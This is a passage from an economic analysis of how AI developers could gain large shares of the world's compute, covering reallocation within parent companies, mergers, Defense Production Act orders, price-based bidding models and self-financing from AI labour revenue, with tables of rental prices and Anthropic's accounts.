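So the whole fleet would have given DeepMind about a fifth of the world's running compute, a little more than twice its actual share. The figure would be 23% if chips took two quarters to enter service instead of one. Google's share of chip sales seems to have held up in 2026, so the figure for the end of that year is probably similar, although Anthropic now buys some TPUs directly.

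Both steps would damage Alphabet's main businesses. The chips behind Google's other products help rank search results and choose advertisements, and advertising brings in over $200 billion a year. Google would not lose all of that, because it could fall back on simpler methods, but a loss of a tenth would be over $20 billion a year. Google's cloud business earns about $40 billion a year from AI if AI's share of its revenue matches the industry's, though DeepMind would keep the part that comes from its own Gemini models. Google would also break its contracts. Anthropic could then drop its commitment to spend at least $114.5 billion, and Google's stake in Anthropic would lose value.

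DeepMind would gain chips equivalent to 1.84 million H100e. Renting that much compute for a year would cost about $27 billion at $1.70 per H100e-hour, the rate OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025. That is probably less than Alphabet would lose by taking the chips from its own customers, so taking them makes sense only if Alphabet can't find compute elsewhere or expects DeepMind's work to be worth far more than search and cloud.

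Alphabet would give up much less if it left existing users alone and favoured DeepMind when handing out new chips, which it can do because Google's fleet is growing so fast. If Google's running compute grew 2.6-fold during 2026, in line with the world's, and everyone except DeepMind kept what they had, DeepMind would end the year with about 7 million H100e, or 17% of the world's running compute. So far, Google plans to split its compute differently in 2026.

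A parent company can also easily withdraw its support. DeepMind has no legal claim on any of these chips, and the executives who allocated them could take them back the following quarter. But no outside supplier can cancel the arrangement, so it is more secure than Anthropic's rental from SpaceX as long as Alphabet's leaders agree to it.

Meta and SpaceX could do the same on a smaller scale. If Meta's lab had received all the compute Meta was running at the end of 2025, it would have had about 11% of the world's running compute instead of 6%.

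### Mergers

A merger combines two companies' compute in a day. SpaceX gained both Colossus sites when it bought xAI in February 2026. Two months later it agreed to supply compute to Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, and took an option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares. It has since completed the purchase. A smaller company that needs chips can sometimes get them fastest by selling itself to a company that has them.

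A leading developer would gain much more compute by merging with a rival. By the estimates above, OpenAI and Anthropic together would have 20% to 28% of the world's running compute at the end of 2026. Competition authorities would have to allow the merger, and the combined company might lose some of its rented capacity. Suppliers often reserve the right to reconsider a contract when a customer changes owners, and Amazon or Google might not want to serve the combined company on the old terms.

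If a company bought a developer that rents its chips, its share of AI compute by ownership would rise only by the chips the developer owns. If Google bought Anthropic, for example, it would gain control of the chips Anthropic uses, but it already owns many of them.

Two developers could also pool their compute without a merger. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The promise isn't legally binding, and OpenAI would judge whether the conditions hold.

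### A government order

The *AI 2027* scenario, for which Dean made his compute forecast, includes the largest sudden transfer of compute in any well-known scenario of this kind. In one of its two endings, the US president uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing the leader, a fictional firm called OpenBrain. The government has most of these companies' compute sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

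Those numbers are somewhat high for the market of late 2026. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI together have roughly 27% to 32% of the world's running compute, and OpenAI has 13% to 16%. Receiving 80% of the other four developers' compute would give OpenAI about 35% to 42%, and receiving all of it would give OpenAI 40% to 48%. To bring OpenAI to 50%, the government would also have to take chips that serve ordinary cloud customers. The American hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, so there would be plenty of these chips to take.

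The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president two main powers over private supply. One is the priorities power, which lets the government require a company to accept an order that serves national defence and fill it before any others. A contractor passes the same priority on to its suppliers. If the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract of this kind, OpenAI's orders for cloud capacity could go to the front of the queue at Amazon or Oracle, and those companies' chip orders could go to the front at Nvidia. The Pentagon uses this power routinely for military equipment.

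The allocations power lets the president decide how materials, services and facilities are distributed. The Commerce Department's rules allow orders that reserve capacity, limit how much of something a company may use, or require a company to take or stop a particular action. A president might use such orders to reserve data-centre capacity for the leader and cap how much its rivals may use. Governments have rarely used the power since the Korean War. To control a product's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. AI chips might well meet that test.

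A forced sale is harder to justify. The original Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. A year earlier, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The government would also owe compensation for property it took. The scenario's order would therefore face a serious court challenge if it transferred ownership of the chips, but would have a better chance if it only changed who could use them.

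That may be enough, because OpenAI and Anthropic already depend on chips that other companies own. The Act protects companies from damages if they break a contract to obey an order issued under the Act. A cloud company that diverted Anthropic's reserved capacity to OpenAI on the president's instructions would probably owe Anthropic nothing, even though Anthropic could not have lost that capacity in an ordinary commercial dispute.

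The Act also provides a less coercive route, in which the president can invite competing companies to make a voluntary agreement for national defence. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. Developers could use such an agreement to pool compute with their rivals' consent.

An order would be limited because most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they don't clearly cover chips in other countries, even those owned by American companies. Courts can also disagree for months about a president's use of emergency or security powers. When the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, judges in California and Washington reached opposite conclusions in two related cases, and both sides appealed. The developer's control would also be conditional, because a president who can assign it half of the world's AI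 compute can reassign that compute to another developer. The government would therefore have at least as much control over the compute as the developer.

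## Who wins when developers bid for the same chips

Unless a government orders otherwise, price determines where most new chips go. Supply grows slowly even when buyers offer more money, so over a single year developers are bidding for a nearly fixed amount of compute, and any gain by one leaves less for the others. Each additional megawatt usually goes to the bidder who values it most.

Suppose a market has five equal blocks of capacity and two bidders. Each figure is what the bidder would earn in a year from one more block, in millions of dollars per megawatt:

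| | 1st block | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 25 | 18 | 12 | 8 | 5 |

The five highest values are 50, 40, 30, 25 and 20, so the leader gets four blocks and everyone else gets one. The price settles between $18 million, the most everyone else would pay for a second block, and $20 million, the value of the leader's fourth. The leader earns $35 million per megawatt on average but would not pay more than $20 million for its last block. Companies and analysts mostly publish averages, so real figures are easy to misread.

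### What a megawatt costs and what it earns

In his August 2026 interview, Patel said that compute cost developers about $10–15 million per megawatt a year, that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, and that SpaceX had sold capacity to Anthropic and Google for $25–40 million. His firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research to the industry, so he has a good view of private prices, but some of his customers benefit when investors believe compute is scarce.

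His figure for the ordinary price of compute is consistent with OpenAI's spending. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was paying about $24 billion a year for 1.9 gigawatts, or $12.6 million per megawatt.

SpaceX's June filing roughly supports the lower of his two SpaceX prices. The 325,000 Nvidia chips in that deal need 470 to 680 megawatts, depending on the mix of H100s and GB200s. Anthropic pays $15 billion a year for them, or $22–32 million per megawatt.

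He gave other revenue figures besides the $50 million. He said that developers earn $30–40 million today, and at another point that Anthropic was making more than $60 million. He seems to mean revenue per megawatt of inference capacity, since he compares it with the cost of that capacity alone. Developers use most of their compute for research and training, so their revenue per megawatt of total capacity is much lower.

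As a rough check, Anthropic's accounts show revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion. The 2.0–2.7 million H100e estimated above for that quarter would draw about 2.2–3.0 gigawatts. Patel put Anthropic at under 2 gigawatts in January and above 5 by December, which suggests perhaps 3.5 gigawatts that quarter.

| Anthropic's yearly revenue per megawatt | With 2.2–3.0 GW | With 3.5 GW |
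|---|---|---|
| All capacity | $23–31 million | $19 million |
| Inference capacity, if it is 40% of the total | $57–77 million | $49 million |
| Inference capacity, if it is 27% of the total | $84–115 million | $72 million |

Patel estimates that developers use 40% of their compute for inference, while Anthropic spent at most 27% on serving paying customers in the first half of the year. The $50 million therefore looks plausible for inference capacity and may already be too low, but it is far too high for all capacity.

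The difference limits what a developer can afford to bid. If 40% of its compute serves customers, the revenue from each megawatt of inference has to cover the cost of 2.5 megawatts. At $13 million per megawatt, a developer needs about $33 million of revenue per inference megawatt to cover its compute bill, before paying any staff.

### Rental prices in late 2026

Rental prices for individual chips come from more varied sources, though most are quoted per chip-hour. A megawatt runs about 690 H100s and a year has 8,760 hours, so an H100 that rents for $2.74 an hour brings in

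690 × 8,760 × $2.74 ≈ $16.6 million per megawatt a year

if it is never idle.

| H100 price | Per hour | Per megawatt a year |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $10 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $14 million |
| Completed neocloud rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $17 million |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $21 million |
| Nebius list price, October 2026 | $4.50 | $27 million |
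| Amazon prepaid blocks, October 2026 | $5.97 | $36 million |

The contract prices come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), so they are not independent of Patel. The best outside check is probably the figure for completed rentals, which comes from an index that gives more weight to larger rentals. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the index had risen 4.6% in 30 days. The advertised median covers 36 listings from 34 providers. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two figures directly because they use different data and periods, and this limitation applies to the whole table. Advertised prices are for customers who want a few machines at once, while a developer signing for a gigawatt over several years pays much less.

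The direction of chip rental prices is clearer than their level. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that checked providers' price lists, found that Amazon's prepaid blocks cost $5.19 per H100-hour as recently as August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that prices have risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI, published those figures using data from the price tracker Ornn. The H200 improves on the H100 only in memory, so its larger price rise suggests that customers are paying mainly for inference.

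Rents are high in China too. SMM's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* reports that in October a Beijing buyer offered 88,000 yuan a month for an H100 server, or about 15 yuan (just over $2) per chip-hour.

Before this year, cloud companies expected the rent on a chip to fall as it aged. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that rents for the H100, a four-year-old design, fell until demand grew enough to fill every available chip, old or new.

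Nebius, a neocloud based in the Netherlands, reports its contracts per megawatt. Morgan Stanley research cited in 龙's *“AI云两强”CoreWeave和Nebius业绩强劲* put the baseline for 2026 at about $12 million per megawatt a year, ordinary second-quarter contracts above $20 million, and contracts of three to six months above $40 million. By the third quarter, new contracts were worth more than $25 million per megawatt a year, according to Zacks' *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026).

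A developer will pay $40 million or more for a megawatt it can use immediately and return in a few months, and about half that for one it must keep for years. The short contract lets it serve customers it would otherwise turn away, with little risk if demand falls. SpaceX's high prices are for this kind of short contract, so they are weak evidence of what developers would pay for most of the compute coming in 2028.

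Patel expected most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. A typical cloud company needs a signed customer before banks will lend it the money to build, so it agrees on a price long before the chips run. SpaceX and Meta can build first with their own money and wait for better offers. According to Webull, an investing platform, Nebius could sell all the capacity it plans for 2027 at current terms but has begun holding some back in the hope of higher prices nearer delivery.

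Nebius's newest contracts are priced above Patel's $20 million per megawatt. But its customers have committed a little over $12 billion since the start of the third quarter, while Anthropic alone has committed tens of times as much, mostly at lower prices. A fair estimate for late 2026 is $10–15 million per megawatt for the large contracts that supply most of the developers' compute, $20–27 million for new contracts of ordinary size, and $40 million or more for urgent short ones.

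### Why the next megawatt is worth less than the average

If Anthropic earns $50 million from a megawatt that costs $13 million, why doesn't it rent every megawatt available? Patel's interviewer asked a version of this question, and expected competition to raise the price of compute until it nearly matched what developers could earn from it.

A developer cannot sell twice as much at the same price. It serves the highest-paying customers first, so to fill more capacity it has to lower its prices or accept work that is worth less to the buyer. A lower price usually applies to existing customers as well. Suppose a 10% increase in sales requires a 3% price cut. Revenue then rises by about 7%, so the next megawatt brings in about 70% of the average, or $35 million instead of $50 million. If the price has to fall 5%, the next megawatt brings in $25 million, and if it has to fall 10%, the extra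 capacity adds no revenue.

A developer's revenue is also higher than its profit. Anthropic gives up part of what customers pay when a cloud company resells Claude, and it has to spend money on sales staff and support for new customers. A developer must also sign a contract for a megawatt years before it knows what the megawatt will earn, so a sensible developer will bid less than its best guess of those earnings.

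However, developers have been short of compute. Second Thoughts describes Anthropic tightening its usage limits and having frequent outages. A company that is turning away customers at its current prices can fill another megawatt without lowering them, so for a while that megawatt earns close to the company's average per megawatt.

The other is research. A developer can use a new megawatt to improve its next model, and its current revenue doesn't reflect what that is worth. A well-run developer would move compute between inference and research until the last megawatt was equally valuable in both. Developers use most of their compute for research, so either they value research very highly or another inference megawatt would earn them much less than $50 million. Patel believes they value research very highly. He expects them to shift more compute into research even as inference becomes more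 profitable, because better models would earn more later. Both explanations are probably partly true, and outsiders cannot measure either.

### A formula for the split

A simple model shows how these values turn into shares. Suppose that a bidder with capacity *C* values its next megawatt at

*a* × *C*^(−*e*).

The number *a* measures how good the bidder is at making money from compute. The number *e* measures how fast the value of another megawatt falls as the bidder gets more. Doubling the bidder's capacity cuts the value of the next megawatt by 29% if *e* is 0.5, by half if *e* is 1, and by three-quarters if *e* is 2.

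Every bidder pays the same compute price and keeps buying until its next megawatt is worth only that price. At that point the next megawatt is worth the same to all of them, since anyone who valued it more would have bought it. If the leader's *a* is *A* times everyone else's, then

*A* × *C*(leader)^(−*e*) = *C*(others)^(−*e*),

so the leader has *A*^(1/*e*) times as much capacity as everyone else, and its share of the total is

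*A*^(1/*e*) / (1 + *A*^(1/*e*)).

With *A* = 4 and *e* = 1, the leader gets four megawatts for every one that goes to the others, or 80%. The result depends a great deal on *e*, and on whether "everyone else" is one bidder or several:

| | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader against one rival with a quarter of its *a* | 94% | 80% | 67% |
| Leader against four such rivals | 80% | 50% | 33% |

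These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured *A* or *e* for any developer. A value of 4 is close to the ratio between Anthropic's $50 million and the $10–15 million at which Patel says almost anyone can make money. His example is renting a rack of recent Nvidia chips, downloading the open-weight Chinese model Kimi and selling access to it online. But that ratio compares one company's average revenue with another's costs, and the rest of the world contains many companies, some as large as Google.

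Current shares suggest a much lower *A*. OpenAI will probably have 13% to 16% of the world's running compute at the end of 2026. If *e* is 1 and compute has already gone to the highest bidders, OpenAI's *a* is only about a sixth of everyone else's combined. To reach 80%, its ability to make money from compute would have to grow more than twentyfold relative to the rest of the world's. The needed improvement is probably smaller, because companies signed for much of today's compute before AI agents became so profitable, and because some owners won't rent out their chips at any price.

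There is one rough clue to *e*. In an edition of a16z's *Charts of the Week*, the average price that customers paid for a million tokens fell from about 90 cents to 50 cents within a year, while the number of tokens they used nearly doubled. If the lower price caused all of the increase, *e* is

ln(90/50) / ln(2) ≈ 0.85,

and a leader with *A* = 4 would get 84% against one rival or 56% against four. But demand was growing anyway, so a doubling caused by price alone would probably have needed a larger cut, which means a higher *e*. On the other hand, a single developer can also take customers from its rivals, so its own *e* could be lower than the whole market's. Developers also learned to produce more tokens per megawatt over this period, so the price of a token and the value of a megawatt did not fall at the same rate.

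*A* can also shrink quickly. A developer earns more from its chips mainly because its models are better, and Epoch AI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. When Patel spoke in August, OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models for safety reasons. He thought this could stop their revenue per megawatt from growing, or reduce it, as cheaper models caught up. If a leader's *A* fell from 4 to 2, its share against one rival would fall from 80% to 67% when *e* is 1.

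### When the buyer moves the price

The formula assumes that no bidder's demand affects the price of compute. That is reasonable for a startup renting a few hundred chips, but a developer that takes a large part of the world's supply pushes up the price it pays.

Suppose a developer rents 5 gigawatts at $15 million per megawatt and wants a sixth, and outbidding other users for it raises the market price to $17 million. The sixth gigawatt costs $17 billion, and if the developer pays the new price for everything, its other 5 gigawatts cost $10 billion more. The extra gigawatt therefore adds $27 billion to its costs, so it is worth buying only if it earns at least that much.

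Long contracts reduce this effect, because capacity already under contract keeps its old price. But a developer that triples its capacity in a year still buys two-thirds of its compute at current prices.

In the same model, if the leader accounts for its own effect on the price and pays one price for everything, its best share with *A* = 4 against one rival falls from 94%, 80% and 67% to about 74%, 61% and 53%. It buys less than it could win because the last few megawatts would make all the others too expensive. A developer that wanted dominance more than profit could ignore the extra cost for as long as its money lasted.

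Patel thinks that large purchases would raise prices considerably. He estimates that for OpenAI and Anthropic together to take about 70% of new compute in 2028, they would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt, two to four times the usual price now. He expects the world to add roughly 70 gigawatts that year, so 70% is 49 gigawatts, and the rent on it would be

49,000 MW × $25–50 million ≈ $1.2–2.5 trillion a year.

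At $13 million per megawatt, the same capacity would cost about $640 billion. Whether the two companies can earn sums that large depends on how fast their revenue grows.

Patel's scenario looks consistent with his other forecasts if rent is $25 million per megawatt. If 40% of the developers' compute serves customers, each megawatt used for inference has to earn about $63 million to cover the rent on all of their compute, and he expects $70–80 million by the end of 2027. If rent is $50 million, each would have to earn $125 million, and he says only that $100 million or more is possible if the developers can keep releasing their best models. The two companies could also put more of their compute into inference, but they want it largely for research.

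His 70% estimate is for both developers together, so it doesn't show that either could take that much alone. If they split the 49 gigawatts equally, each would get 35% of the new supply. They would also be each other's strongest competitor, and part of the price rise would come from their bidding against each other.

### Who keeps the gain

A megawatt that earns $50 million and costs $13 million leaves $37 million before other costs, but the developer may not keep it. Every company between the chip factory and the customer can try to raise its price, and those whose products are hardest to replace will get the most.

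Patel thinks customers get most of the value. He cites the trading firm Jane Street, which he says makes far more from AI models than it pays for them, and Meta, which uses them to improve its advertising systems. Jane Street sponsors the podcast on which he said this, and no public data confirms his claim. But the claim is consistent with prices falling when customers can choose between similar models.

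Cloud owners with chips ready to use have gained quickly. The computing equipment for a megawatt costs $40–50 million by Patel's figures. At $45 million, and ignoring running costs, the owner recovers its money at very different speeds depending on the rent:

| Yearly rent per megawatt | Time to recover the cost of the equipment |
|---|---|
| $12 million | 3.8 years |
| $25 million | 1.8 years |
| $40 million | 1.1 years |

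Nebius reports a similar figure. It expects its newest contracts to pay back their cost in 19 months, down from 22 a quarter earlier. Customers now prepay more than the full cost of the equipment their contracts require, up from 50–60% in the second quarter, so they are in effect financing equipment that Nebius owns.

Little of this has reached Nebius's profits yet. Zacks reports third-quarter revenue of $981 million, operating income of $50 million and a small net loss. The revenue included about $325 million in one-off payments, without which Nebius would have made an operating loss. Much of the rest came from older, cheaper contracts, while Nebius was already paying to expand. IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026) cites the research firm GlobalData, which says that neoclouds spend far more cash than they generate and borrow most of the difference.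 GlobalData also warns that chip makers helped finance some of this growth, so a slowdown in AI demand could cause losses for chip makers, neoclouds, customers and lenders at once.

Chip and memory makers profit when cloud owners buy hardware. In its October quarter, Nvidia sold its products for about four times what it spent making them. Memory makers' contract prices for DRAM had more than tripled by March 2026, according to another edition of a16z's *Charts of the Week*. Patel says memory makers earned almost nothing from AI in 2023 but now gain much more than TSMC.

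Rents for compute can rise faster than equipment prices. SpaceX could raise its rent as soon as it saw what Anthropic would pay, while equipment makers often sell at prices agreed long before delivery. Patel expects equipment prices to catch up over time. If the equipment for a megawatt rose from $45 million to $70 million, an owner charging $25 million a year would need 2.8 years to recover its cost instead of 1.8, and the extra $25 million per megawatt would go to Nvidia and the memory makers.

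Higher hardware prices apply to every bidder, so they don't by themselves change who gets the chips. But they leave the leading developer with less money for its next round of bids and give it a reason to stop renting. Patel suggested that Anthropic would borrow at 20% interest to build its own capacity rather than rent from SpaceX at $50 million per megawatt. Interest on $45 million of equipment would be $9 million a year, and writing the equipment off over five years would add another $9 million. Even with power and a building included, the total is well below $50 million. But until the new data centre is ready, an owner with working chips can charge far more than they cost.

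## Reinvesting revenue from automated labour in hardware

A developer that rents chips can run AI workers on them, sell the work and spend the revenue on renting more chips. If each round pays for a larger fleet than the last, the developer can keep raising its bids for chips out of its own earnings for as long as it finds customers. Automated labour, the work that AI systems do in place of paid people, matters here because the market for it is so large. People earn roughly half of the world's income by working, which is many times what businesses spend on software.

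### Where the argument comes from

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run effects of advanced AI, gave an early, detailed version of the argument in a two-part June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that once a chip costing tens of thousands of dollars can do work that earns skilled people more than that each year, its owner recovers the price quickly and wants to buy more. Shulman expected the same profits to pay for factories and robots, and thought the number of robots might double in a year or less.

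Economists also argue that AI workers would remove a limit on growth. A company can normally buy more machines but can't make more workers, so each new machine has fewer people to run it and adds less than the last. With AI, the company could buy more workers too. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case for and against this in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They found it plausible that the world economy would then grow many times faster than it does now, but warned against high confidence.

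*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) describes Epoch AI's simulation of this reinvestment loop, which anyone can run. In the model, investment buys chips, and chips together with better software raise effective compute. AI can then do a larger fraction of the economy's tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output buys more chips. A single decision-maker chooses how much to invest to make people best off over time, and loses part of the value of any investment that it increases too fast. With the default settings, the best plan was to invest trillions of dollars a year in AI immediately, far more than anyone was spending. Real investors hold back partly because they don't know when the automation will arrive, whereas the decision-maker in GATE does.

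Shulman and GATE cover AI's total growth, and GATE doesn't model competing developers, so it can't predict any company's share. Dylan Patel applies the loop to single companies. In his account, a developer can now spend $10 on inference capacity, earn $50 from it, and put the profit into training its next model. Anthropic and OpenAI covered their losses with investors' money until early 2026, and he says they now pay for more and more of their growth out of revenue.

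### A growth factor for self-financed compute

One year's revenue pays for the following year's compute, so a developer's fleet grows without outside money by the factor

(fraction of capacity selling work) × (revenue per megawatt of that capacity) × (fraction of revenue spent on compute) ÷ (compute price).

If a developer has 1,000 megawatts, uses 40% of them to serve customers, and earns $50 million a year from each of those 400 megawatts, its annual revenue is $20 billion. If it spends 80% of that, or $16 billion, on compute at $13 million per megawatt, it can rent 1,230 megawatts, which is a growth factor of 1.23.

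At $25 million per megawatt, the same $16 billion rents only 640 megawatts. The factor is 0.64, and the fleet shrinks unless investors or lenders make up the difference. The loop breaks even at $16 million per megawatt, which is just above what large contracts cost now and below the price of new contracts of ordinary size.

A higher price takes time to have this effect, because most leases last for years. If the developer's first 1,000 megawatts stay at $13 million each, they cost $13 billion, and the developer can rent another 120 megawatts at $25 million each with the remaining $3 billion. The fleet still grows by 12% that year. It shrinks only as the old leases run out and the developer renews them at the new price.

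The factor is very sensitive to how well the developer's models sell. With 40% of capacity selling work and 80% of revenue going to compute, it comes to:

| Revenue per megawatt of inference capacity | Compute price of $13 million | $20 million | $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 1.23 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| $75 million | 1.85 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| $100 million | 2.46 | 1.60 | 1.28 |

A factor above 1 doesn't guarantee a rising share, because the world's compute grows too. On Patel's figures, the world's AI capacity will grow 1.6-fold in 2027, from about 80 gigawatts to 130. A developer that started the year with 10% of the world's capacity and grew 1.23-fold would end it with less than 8%. To keep its share at today's prices, it would need about $66 million per megawatt of inference capacity.

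### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's prospectus makes it possible to test the loop without knowing how many megawatts the company has, because Anthropic publishes its revenue per dollar of compute. This ratio equals the product of the first two terms of the growth factor divided by the compute price. Tom's Hardware reports that it rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The ratios for the other quarters below are revenue divided by compute and infrastructure expenses, using totals from the filings and quarterly revenue from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

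| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar | Growth factor if 80% of revenue went to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.40 | 0.3 |
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion | $0.67 | 0.5 |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | 1.1 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | 1.7 |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.71 | 1.4 |

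On this measure, the loop began to sustain itself only in early 2026. Anthropic attributes the improvement to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand surged, revenue rose while the compute bill stayed at the level set by the old contracts.

The 80% in the last column is too high for Anthropic. The company spent about 19% of first-half revenue on marketing and payments to cloud companies that resell Claude, and it also has to pay its staff. Its adjusted operating income, which leaves out pay in shares and a charitable donation programme, was $2.5 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tribune. Adding the $9.9 billion it spent on compute gives $12.4 billion, or 73% of revenue. That is about the most it could have spent on compute without outside money, so its growth factor for the quarter was 12.4 ÷ 9.9, or 1.25. The same calculation gives 1.40 for the second quarter.

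Most of the decline comes from the $5 billion Anthropic spent on short-term rentals in the third quarter. If it paid about $4.50 per H100e-hour, as Google pays SpaceX, the same chips on a long contract at $1.25 would have cost about $1.4 billion. That would have made the quarter's compute bill $6.3 billion and the growth factor about 2. Anthropic told investors that it expects to use more short-term compute in the near term.

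The compute Anthropic added in the third quarter also earned less than the compute it added in the second. From the first quarter to the second, its compute bill rose by $2.2 billion and its revenue by $6.8 billion, or $3.15 for each extra dollar spent on compute. From the second quarter to the third, the bill rose by $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, or about $1.25 per extra dollar. After Anthropic's other costs, that $1.25 leaves a little less than the dollar spent on compute. This comparison understates the return on the new chips, because some went to research and some probably arrived late in the quarter. But if the next few quarters look the same, the growth factor will fall towards 1.

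Sales have kept growing quickly since then. Anthropic's run rate, its current revenue multiplied up to a full year, reached $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (Khaleej Times, 2026). That is 14% growth in a month, about the same pace as the 47% growth from July to September reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In the second quarter, revenue had grown 144%.

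Anthropic's five largest contracts with stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year once all the capacity is running. To pay for that with 73% of its revenue, Anthropic would need to earn about $141 billion a year, or 1.7 times the October run rate. If its run rate grew by $10 billion a month, it would reach that level in six months. This estimate leaves out its smaller contracts and any further short-term rentals.

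So far Anthropic has needed little outside money for its compute. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that the company had raised about $141 billion by the end of June and still had $131 billion. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash in the first half of 2026, though NDTV Profit notes that part of this came from the timing of payments. The companies that rent chips to Anthropic have borrowed heavily to buy them, so Anthropic is financing its rent from revenue but not the hardware.

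### Two trillion dollars of capex

Patel expects about $2 trillion of capex in 2027, and the developers' revenue is small by comparison. Anthropic's October run rate is 4% of that capex. If the developers spent 80% of their revenue on capex, they would need $2.5 trillion a year in revenue to pay for all of it.

Comparing developers' revenue with capex understates how much compute they can get, because a renter pays for a chip over several years. The owner of a megawatt spends about $45 million on computing equipment at the start, while the tenant pays about $13 million a year. If Anthropic and OpenAI together earned $500 billion in 2027 and spent 80% of it on rent, that $400 billion would equal a fifth of the capex. But at $13 million per megawatt, they could rent 31 gigawatts, or 24% of the 130 gigawatts that Patel's figures imply for the end of that year. At $20 million, they could rent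 20 gigawatts, or 15%.

Dwarkesh also doubted that anyone should expect revenue to ever catch up with capex, because a company that expects to grow spends more on new capacity than it earns from its existing capacity, and Patel agreed. The gap is therefore normal for a growing industry, but someone has to lend or invest the difference. A developer funds the reinvestment loop with its own money only through the rent it pays.

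### A million workers per gigawatt

Dwarkesh suggested a way to estimate what a gigawatt might earn if AI could fully replace white-collar workers. He assumed that a gigawatt could run about a million AI workers. At a salary of $100,000 each,

1,000,000 workers × $100,000 = $100 billion a year.

That is $100 million per megawatt of inference capacity, twice the $50 million that Patel says Anthropic has earned. If 40% of capacity were used for paid work, the growth factor would be 2.46 at today's compute price, and the loop would still grow if revenue were only $30 million per megawatt.

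A million AI workers per gigawatt means one kilowatt each, enough to run about 1.2 H100e of recent Nvidia chips. Renting that capacity costs about $13,000 a year. Each worker has to bring in much more than this, because the revenue also has to cover the developer's research compute and other costs. With the same 40% and 80%, the loop breaks even if each worker brings in about $41,000 a year, or $78,000 if a megawatt costs $25 million a year.

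Dwarkesh himself thought the $100 billion was "surprisingly low". He pointed out that today's models can't do a whole white-collar job, yet Anthropic already earns half as much per megawatt. One explanation is that a person works about 2,000 hours a year, while a chip can run for 8,760. A million AI workers running all the time would therefore do the work of about 4.4 million people, worth $440 billion at the same wage. Dwarkesh expected full automation to bring in "many hundreds of billions" per gigawatt.

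All of these figures depend on the estimate of a million workers per gigawatt, which he assumed without deriving. The actual number depends on the model's size, how much reasoning each task takes, and how efficiently the software uses the chips. A model that needed ten times as much compute per worker would earn $10 billion per gigawatt at human wages, which is less than the rent.

### What happens to wages and prices

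Dwarkesh's calculation assumes that a million additional workers could earn the same salary as existing ones. Patel objected that a million new software engineers would lower the price of software engineering. The United States employs fewer than two million software developers, so one gigawatt of AI engineers would increase that workforce by more than half.

A falling price limits how far the loop can go. Suppose that revenue per megawatt falls as the developer's capacity grows, in proportion to *C*^(−*e*), the rule used above for the value of the next megawatt. The growth factor falls with it, and the loop stops when the factor reaches 1. A developer that starts with a factor of *g* can therefore multiply its capacity by at most

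*g*^(1/*e*)

out of its own revenue.

| Starting growth factor | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.23 ($50 million per megawatt) | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 2.46 ($100 million per megawatt) | 6-fold | 2.5-fold |

Even at Dwarkesh's $100 million per megawatt, a developer might become unable to fund its own growth before it had tripled in size. If it started with 10% to 16% of the world's compute, that growth would not be enough to give it most of the total.

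The reply is that the limit moves as models improve. A better model can do jobs that the previous one couldn't, and each new kind of work is another market where AI labour is still scarce. The developer also learns to do more work with each megawatt. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 while preserving the company's margins, because part of the lower price came from greater efficiency. If a developer halves its price and doubles the work it gets from a megawatt, its revenue per megawatt stays the same.

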